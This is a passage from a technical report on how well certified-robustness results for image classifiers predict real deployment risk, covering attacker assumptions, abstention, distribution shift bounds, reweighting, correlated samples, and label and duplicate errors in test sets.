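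One remedy is to certify robustness to the changes that attackers are likely to make. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) did this for rotation and reported 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The argument from certificates to attacked inputs still holds, with rotations as the perturbation set, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image and then adds a sticker.

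Mangal and colleagues defend certificates for small-norm changes as a minimal requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against the stronger attacker. This argument is correct, and it means a low certified accuracy is worth investigating whatever the attacker can do. But a high certified accuracy doesn't bound the risk from stickers or rotations.

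### A system that differs from the certified network

Researchers usually run the certifier on the images that enter the network, but in a deployed system the attacker may alter a photograph before software resizes it, crops it and adjusts its contrast. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) observe in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that earlier work typically studied certifiers in isolation from the rest of the system.

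Some of these steps are easy to account for. If preprocessing can enlarge a change by a factor of at most K, a certificate of radius r at the network's input covers changes of size up to r/K in the photograph. Doubling the contrast, for example, reduces a radius of 0.25 to 0.125. Averaging each block of four pixels into one has K = ½ under the ℓ2 norm, so it doubles the radius.

Cropping can be much harder if a second program finds the object and decides where to crop. A tiny change to the photograph could move the crop by one pixel, and the shifted image may be far outside the certified radius. No finite K describes such a step, so the evaluator would have to certify the cropping program and the network together.

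Combining certified networks can also break the guarantee. Suppose a system runs network A first and uses network B whenever A's answer fails its robustness check. A labels the clean input correctly and has a certificate for it. The attacker alters the input slightly so that A's check fails, and B returns a different label with its own certificate. Both certificates are valid, but the attacker has changed the system's answer. RRISE has a related problem because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, while the system returns the surrogate network's label. Even a system that runs exactly the certified network may round numbers in a way the proof does not cover, a gap that Jin and colleagues exploited.

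### Attackers who choose the clean input

Theorem 5.3 averages over clean inputs, so it assumes that the attacker has no say in which ones arrive. This might suit someone who tampers with the pictures from a camera that other people point. Gilmer and colleagues found it unrealistic for most of the attacks they could think of. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
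|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Illegal streaming of a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that defeats face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

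Research on small perturbations fits the top row best, but they had no convincing real case for that row in 2018. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no clean input to measure a distance from. Even when there is a clean input, an attacker may have an easier method, such as knocking over a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it.

If attackers can choose any input, their simplest attack is to submit ordinary inputs unaltered until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Training for robustness often makes it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs.

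An attacker who can try altering several inputs is more likely to succeed than one limited to a single input. With a certified accuracy of 61%, the probability that five independent inputs are all correctly classified and certified is 0.61⁵, or about 8%. There is therefore about a 92% probability that at least one is misclassified or uncertified, and so might be open to attack.

The attacker's success rate can be lower than 92%, because an uncertified input may still be robust. On one of the MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a fast certifier failed on 18.3% of the images, but an allowed change could break only 14.45%. Five random images therefore include at least one uncertified image 64% of the time and at least one breakable image 54% of the time. The attacker's success rate against the 61% classifier is likewise somewhere below 92%, but certificates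 alone aren't enough to determine how far below.

An average risk that seems low still gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The adversarial risk has to be below about 0.05% for 100 random inputs to include a breakable one at most 5% of the time. To show that with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to certify about 5,800 inputs without one failure.

An attacker who knows the network does not have to rely on random inputs. They can run the certifier on a large collection of images and attack only those that are not certified. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point about published certificates, which an attacker can use to rule out places to search. If the attacker can submit any image in the population, the expected VRA guarantees nothing unless it is 100%.

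### Certification at the time of use

The certifier can run on every input the deployed system receives, as well as on test inputs before deployment. Mangal and colleagues define a system that returns the network's label F(x) if the certifier succeeds at x and abstains otherwise. They prove in Theorem 5.4 that if this system returns a label for x, then x is not an adversarial example.

Suppose the system returns a label for x, which may be an altered version of some clean input x″. The certificate shows that every point within ε of x has the same label as x. The attacker moved the input by at most ε, so x″ is one of those points, and the network would have given it the same label, F(x″) = F(x).

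Nothing in this proof refers to a population or a sample. It holds for each input separately, however unusual, and the attacker may pick the clean input. It still requires the attacker to respect the radius and the certifier to cover the system actually in use. (With randomized smoothing, each certificate also keeps its small chance of error.)

The conclusion is narrower than the phrase "not an adversarial example" suggests. The theorem rules out a changed prediction, but the network may have been wrong about x″ to begin with. Lorenz and colleagues overstate the result when they describe such a certificate as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, because someone may well have manipulated it without changing the prediction.

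An attacker who makes changes larger than the certified radius can even obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for changes that are large in the ℓ2 norm but smooth and nearly colourless, so the result looks like a natural photograph in slightly different light. They also required the smoothed classifier to give the same wrong label to most noisy copies of the altered image, which produces a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with noise level 0.50, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the altered images had a smaller average radius than the unaltered ones, 0.38 against 0.61. As Ghiasi and colleagues note, these certificates are all true, and the clean image lies outside the certified radius. A large radius therefore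 does not indicate that an image is unaltered.

If the attacker stays within the radius and the correct label is constant there, the system returns a wrong label only where the network mislabels the clean input. An attack therefore cannot raise the rate of wrong answers above the network's error rate on clean inputs. Estimating that error rate still depends on the test set and the assumption about the population.

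The attacker can make the system abstain. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that any defence of this kind, even with a complete certifier, rejects some inputs that it would have classified correctly. The check at an altered input x′ covers everything within ε of x′, and that region can extend up to 2ε from the clean input. A label change 1.5ε from the clean input can therefore make the check fail, even though no permitted attack could reach it.

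If the network is correct and certified at radius 2ε around the clean input, then a Lipschitz certifier's check at radius ε succeeds at every point within ε of that input, which covers every point the attacker can reach. The share of inputs still answered correctly under attack is therefore at least the certified accuracy at 2ε. The smaller LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 71.2% at radius 36/255 and 59.2% at 72/255. With a check at 36/255, it would correctly answer 71.2% of the test images without an attack, and at least 59.2% under any attack within that radius.

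Without the check, the same network would be correct on at least 71.2% of attacked images but could be wrong on all of the other 28.8%. The check reduces wrong answers but may also remove up to 12 percentage points of correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when the system abstains. An email filter can leave a message for a person to review later, but a car detecting obstacles cannot wait. The check also has to be fast, which is why Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks over smoothing for this purpose.

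Lorenz and colleagues show how often a certifier can abstain when the attacker has more power than the theorem allows. They added poisoned examples to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular pattern. The network behaved normally during evaluation, but the certifier failed on inputs that contained the pattern. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. Almost every input then went to the fallback, which a company would normally have built to handle a small fraction of them.

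## When deployment inputs are not sampled like the test set

A company that treats 61% certified accuracy on a test set as a forecast for its own system makes three assumptions about sampling:

- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the clean inputs that the system will receive.
- The test inputs are independent draws from that distribution.
- The average over all inputs is the number that matters, and no important group does much worse.

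Any of these assumptions can fail on its own. Frames from a hundred video clips filmed on the deployment streets may have the right distribution, but neighbouring frames in a clip are not independent. A random sample of patients may satisfy the first two assumptions and still produce an average that hides the classifier's failures on a rare disease.

Ordinary certificates remain valid when deployment inputs are not sampled like the test set. A proof that the label is constant around a foggy photograph is as sound as a proof about a clear one. But the certifier may succeed on far fewer foggy photographs, so its success rate on the test set no longer predicts its success rate in deployment.

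### Two bounds for a changed population

Let P be the population from which the test set was sampled and Q the population in deployment. Let F be the event that a labelled input is misclassified or not certified. The certified risk is P(F) for the test population and Q(F) for the deployment population.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Since F is an event,

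Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q).

The second bound uses the density ratio w = q/p, which is how many times as common an input is in deployment as in the test population. If M is its largest value, then

Q(F) = ∫ w · p over F ≤ M · P(F).

If the certified risk was 39% before the shift, a total variation distance of 5% raises the bound to 44%, and a density ratio of at most 1.2 raises it to 46.8%. For a risk of 0.03%, the same two shifts give bounds of 5.03% and 0.036%. A safety argument about a very small risk therefore needs a limit on the density ratio, because even if the total variation distance is small, all of the shifted probability could fall on new failures.

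The density ratio is infinite if deployment includes any kind of input that the old population lacked. A mixed bound still applies if the ratio is at most M outside a set of inputs that has probability ε in deployment. Then Q(F) ≤ M · P(F) + ε. If M = 1.2 and 2% of deployment images come from an unfamiliar camera, a risk of 39% on the old population becomes at most 48.8%. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses an inequality of this form to bound the failure probability under an unknown distribution of perturbations, given the failure probability under uniform random perturbations inside a box. There, ε is the probability that a perturbation from the unknown distribution falls outside the box.

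Nobody can reliably compute M or the total variation distance from samples of photographs. A classifier that separates test images from new ones can give only a lower bound. If it is right on 75% of a balanced mixture, the total variation distance is at least 50%. If it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. A large distance does not prove that the risk has risen. Light fog in every new image could make the two populations easy to tell apart while hardly changing certified accuracy.

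A more direct check is to run the certifier on recent inputs from deployment. This needs no labels, and the share of inputs without a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are misclassified or uncertified. An increase in the uncertified share from 30% to 45% would be a clear warning. But the check cannot detect inputs that are misclassified and still have a valid certificate. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) has the same limitation. Its bound assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not. Without that assumption, the bound would need an extra term that unlabelled data cannot identify.

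### Reweighting the test set

A developer who knows how the population has changed can estimate certified risk much more closely than either bound does. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test photographs show night scenes, and the classifier is correct and certified on 40% of these and on 65% of the daytime ones. Certified accuracy on the test set is then 63.75%. If half of the photographs in deployment are night scenes, and each kind looks the same as in the test set, the expected certified accuracy is 52.5%, so the certified risk is 47.5%. The total variation distance is 45%, so the first bound only limits the risk to 81%. The largest density ratio is 10, so the second bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

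Importance weighting extends this calculation to any change with a known density ratio. Each test input gets the weight wᵢ = q/p, and the estimate of the new risk is Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, a night photograph has weight 10 and a daytime one about 0.53.

The weights make the estimate less precise because a few inputs now count for a great deal. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

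(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 1,900 instead of 10,000, and the 95% margin grows from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. If the test set had only 20 night photographs, the effective sample size would be about 80. Collecting more night photographs would narrow the margin much more than collecting more photographs of every kind.

For most changes nobody knows the density ratio, and errors in the estimated weights cause errors in the estimated risk. Weighting also cannot make up for inputs missing from the test set. If the test set has no photographs of snow, we cannot learn how the classifier handles snow by reweighting the other photographs.

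### Operational profiles

Software engineers use the term operational profile for an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
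2. Estimate the share λᵢ of each cell that the classifier mislabels.
3. Estimate the probability πᵢ that an input in deployment falls in that cell.
4. Add up the products πᵢλᵢ to get the probability of misclassification per input.

The second step measures an average over the cell, while a certificate concerns the worst point in it. Certificates can still be used to set λᵢ, which is zero if the classifier is correct and certified over the whole cell. Setting λᵢ to 1 for every other cell gives a cautious upper bound, which is a certified risk weighted by the operational profile.

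Zhao and colleagues tried the method on artificial two-dimensional data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. A program can examine every cell in two dimensions, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels in an image. For the image datasets, they therefore examined only a sample of cells and compressed the images before estimating how common each kind of image was. They describe these case studies as simplified. Later work from the same group included a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot.

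The operational profile is the least reliable part of the estimate for images, because it requires the kind of density estimate that made Zhang and Sun's accuracy ceiling doubtful. By the first bound above, if the estimated profile differs from the true one by a total variation distance of 3%, the weighted risk is off by at most 3 percentage points. A coarse profile over a few conditions, such as night, rain and camera type, is easier to justify than one over millions of cells, but it assumes that the test images are typical within each condition.

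### A certificate for average accuracy

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a classifier's accuracy on every population near the original one. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing inputs from the two populations that have the same label. This distance limits only how far inputs move on average, unlike the Wasserstein-∞ distance in the previous section, which limits how far every input moves.

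Their classifier adds random noise to the input once and returns the network's label for that noisy copy. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the noisy copies of two inputs that are d apart. The bound must increase with d and be concave. If the populations are at most ε apart, the accuracies differ by at most ψ(ε). The argument is short:

1. Pair the inputs of the two populations so that the average distance is at most ε.
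2. For a pair at distance d, the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d), by the total variation bound above.
3. Because ψ is concave and increasing, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise of level σ, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. With σ = 0.5 and an average ℓ2 shift of 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 points. The noise makes the total variation bound useful because it makes the distributions of two slightly different photographs overlap. Without it, their total variation distance is 1.

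Unlike a certificate for a single input, this one guarantees the share of correct answers, not that any particular answer is stable. It also covers an attacker who can decide how much to change each image, for example by leaving robust images alone and using the whole allowance on fragile ones. Computing it takes little computation. Kumar and colleagues computed a certificate for CIFAR-10 from 100,000 noisy samples in about 25 seconds, while Cohen and colleagues needed that many samples for one image.

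With σ = 1.00 and an average shift of 0.1, the loss is at most 4 points. The method in the previous section, which used certified radii, lost at least 15 points for the same noise and shift. However, that method applies to the majority vote, while this one applies to a classifier that classifies a single noisy copy of each input and usually starts from a lower accuracy.

The same theorem works with other distances, such as the size of a change in colour balance. In one experiment, the classifier kept a single randomly chosen colour channel and rescaled its brightness, so changing the strength of the red, green or blue light had no effect. Certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that predefined distances may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather.

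In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) bound the average loss over nearby populations instead of the accuracy. They object that a certificate for one input does not show whether the prediction is right or how well the classifier performs on the population. Certified accuracy already addresses the first objection by counting only correct predictions, and a confidence interval addresses the second for an unchanged population. Their bound also covers a shift in the population, but in practice they substitute the training data for the unknown population, so the bound still needs an allowance for sampling error.

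### Accuracy under attack on shifted images

These bounds cover the worst possible shift of a given size, but several groups have measured what happens under particular shifts. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 correlated with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.1. The correlation also held for CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and fog, and for CINIC-10, which takes images from another source.

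Li, Wang and colleagues objected that this finding rested on three shifts and 39 models with similar designs. For their own benchmark, *OODRobustBench* (2023), they attacked 706 models under 23 shifts, made up of newly collected data sets and 15 types of corruption. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and by 27 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Fog alone lowered it by 30 points on CIFAR-10.

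They too found a strong linear relation between the original and the shifted scores. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Accuracy under attack, original images | Accuracy under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| BDM (larger version) | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| AWP | 60.1% | 38.2% |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% |

BDM loses more points than FBF on the shifted images (26 against 18), but it keeps a larger share of its original score (63% against 58%). Between these two models, each point gained on the original images comes with about 0.7 points on the shifted ones. The table therefore supports a milder conclusion than that of Li, Wang and colleagues, who argue that progress on the original images brings diminishing returns because the best models lose the most points.

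The relation also has exceptions that matter when choosing a model. HAT scores slightly higher than AWP on the original images but 3 points lower on the shifted ones. Gaussian noise lowers HAT's score by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. The shifted score is an average with arbitrary weights. Half of it comes from four newly collected data sets and half from the corruptions, a mixture that few real systems will encounter.

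In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several sources of images and tested them on a source not used in training. The next table shows results for their adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy, familiar sources | Ordinary accuracy, new source | Under attack, familiar sources | Under attack, new source |
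|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue from hospitals) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

At the new hospital, ordinary accuracy fell by 4 points, but accuracy under attack fell by 22. A company that checked only ordinary accuracy after moving to a new site would have missed the larger drop.

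### Certified accuracy on shifted images

These results come from attacks, so they do not show how certified accuracy changes. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) measures that change for randomized smoothing. It reports the average certified radius, which counts the radius of a misclassified image as zero and equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

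| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.600 | 0.256 |
| Noise and a consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.736 | 0.395 |
| FourierMix and a two-level consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.750 | 0.397 |

With noise training alone, the average radius fell by 21% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and by 57% on corrupted ImageNet images. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, which change an image gradually across large areas, reduced the radius by 74% on ImageNet. Pixelation and added noise, which change fine detail, reduced it much less. Sun and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, while natural images contain little fine detail. Training with this noise therefore mostly prepares a network for changes in fine detail.

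Their own method, FourierMix, alters training images across the whole range of frequencies. It ties with the method in the second row on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the ordinary test set does not show that FourierMix does better on corrupted ones, 0.460 against 0.439.

Some shifts do less damage. When Alhamoud and colleagues also certified smoothed networks on the unseen source in PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6%. The drop in certified accuracy was four times as large at the new hospital as on PACS. A standard measure of visual similarity did not predict the loss. Photographs were the least similar to the other PACS sources, yet the networks' certified radii against shifting or rescaling an image were larger on photographs than on the sources used for training.

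Both studies used smoothing, and there is less evidence for other certifiers. Mao and colleagues report that certified training made networks more robust on the corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, though some trends differed between the two datasets.

Certified accuracy on the original test set therefore poorly predicts certified accuracy at a new hospital or on a foggy road. The reliable way to estimate it is to label a few hundred images from the new setting and certify those. With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points, far less than many of the drops reported here.

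### Certificates that depend on the population

Some newer certificates stop being valid when the population changes. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (November 2026) proposed a substitute for smoothing certificates that takes less computation. It approves an input if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, which is set by running the ordinary certifier on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The method guarantees that, on average, an attack can change the prediction and still get the input approved for at most a share α of future inputs, with α set to 5% in the main experiments.

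On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, this reduced the number of network runs needed for a certificate from 1,950 to one, although the label still required 50. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

The guarantee requires clean inputs in deployment to be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information. If the population changes, the bounds above apply to false approvals too, so a density ratio of up to 2 raises the limit from 5% to 10%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent inputs, which is practical because calibration needs no labels. But the limit is an average over all inputs, and they note that the rate can exceed 5% in uncommon classes. In principle, a class making up 5% of the population could have a false approval on every input while the average stayed within the limit.

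### Frames from the same clip

The binomial intervals earlier in the report also assume independent test inputs. Suppose an evaluator runs a certifier on 10,000 video frames from 100 clips of 100 frames each. Frames in one clip share a street, lighting and a camera, so the certifier tends to succeed on many of them or on few.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip, m the number of frames per clip and n the total. Each frame's result has variance q(1 − q), and each pair from the same clip adds a covariance of ρq(1 − q). The variance of the measured certified accuracy is therefore

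[q(1 − q)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. For m = 100 and ρ = 0.2 it is 20.8, so the 10,000 frames give an estimate about as precise as 480 independent frames would. At a certified accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if all 10,000 frames were independent.

More frames from the same 100 clips would hardly help, because they could never be equivalent to more than 500 independent frames, however many were taken. Taking only every tenth frame leaves 1,000 frames with a design effect of 2.8, equivalent to about 360 independent frames. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed on ImageNet, this would cut the computing time from almost 13 days to just over one. Computing 10,000 certificates on ten frames from each of 1,000 clips would be equivalent to using about 3,600 independent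 frames.

An evaluator can account for the correlation within clips without knowing ρ by computing certified accuracy for each clip and treating the 100 results as the sample. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √100.

The right sampling unit depends on the claim. Thousands of tissue images from one unseen hospital can give a precise estimate for that hospital, but they count as a sample of only one for claims about new hospitals in general.

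Using an image repeatedly has the same effect as using neighbouring frames. The 100,000 samples in the CIFAR-10 certificates of Kumar and colleagues must include repeats, since the data set has only 60,000 images. Their confidence limit is calculated for 100,000 independent draws, so it should be looser when applied to new images.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

A test image that also appears in the training data is not a fair draw from the population, because the network has already learned its label. In *Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates* (2020), Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set.

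Duplicate images can inflate certified accuracy. If a network succeeds on 6,100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including all 330 duplicates, its score on the remaining images is 59.7% instead of 61%, so the inflation is at most 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a score of 40% could be as low as 33.3% without the duplicates. The real inflation is probably smaller, since a network would have succeeded on some of these images anyway.

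Wrong test labels usually push the score the other way. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. The checks confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels and 5.8% of the ImageNet validation labels. These are minimum rates because the program may have missed some errors.

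Each wrong label can change the count of successes by at most one, so errors at these rates can shift certified accuracy by at most 0.54 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on ImageNet. A mislabelled image counts against a network that recognises the true object and in favour of one that has learned the same mistake from the training labels. The effect is small for most comparisons on CIFAR-10, but it is too large to ignore when estimating very small risks, because even a perfect classifier would appear to have a certified risk of 0.54%. An evaluator who wants to show a risk below 0.01% has to check the label of every apparent failure and look for wrong labels among the successes.

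### Weak classes behind a good average

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If a network succeeds on 60% of one class, the 95% interval for that class runs from about 57% to 63%, three times as wide as the interval for the full test set. To make all ten class intervals hold at once, the evaluator can allow each an error probability of 0.5%, which widens this interval to about 4.4 points on either side of 60%.

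Croce and colleagues studied attacks on RobustBench models and found that results differed greatly between classes, with deer especially vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. More robust models generally had smaller differences relative to their average result, though some training methods increased them.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy for each CIFAR-10 class. One smoothed classifier had an overall certified accuracy of 69.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but only 26% in its worst class. The other nine classes therefore averaged 73.8%. If the worst class made up half of deployment inputs, certified accuracy would be about 50%.

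If only the class frequencies change, and the distribution of images within each class stays the same, overall certified accuracy cannot fall below that of the worst class. The worst-class figure also matters when an attacker can choose which class to submit, because the attacker will choose the one with the lowest certified accuracy.

However, the 26% comes from only 13 successes in 50 images. The Clopper-Pearson interval is about 15% to 40%, and it doesn't account for the downward bias from picking the lowest of ten results. If all ten classes had a true rate of 69%, the lowest result, with 50 images per class, would average about 59%. Chance cannot explain a result of 26%, so the class is almost certainly weak, but its true rate may be somewhat higher than measured.

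Jin, Huang and colleagues also propose a training method that penalises the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other one. Reducing this eigenvalue tends to reduce the error in the worst class. In one of the larger improvements, worst-class certified accuracy rose from 32% to 42%, a difference of five images. Even if the worst class was the same for both networks and the new network succeeded on every image the old one did, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The improvements are in the same direction across noise levels and radii, but these results all come from the same 500 test images.

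Their comparison on Tiny ImageNet has a further problem. They picked the class on which the original network did worst, then compared the two networks on 50 images of that class. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 labelled validation images per class, so they probably used the same images for both steps. If so, the original network probably did worse on those images than it would on others of the same class, and almost any retrained network would have looked better. Using half the images to choose the class and the other half to compare the networks would avoid this, but with 25 images the 95% interval for a rate near 25% would span more than 30 percentage points.
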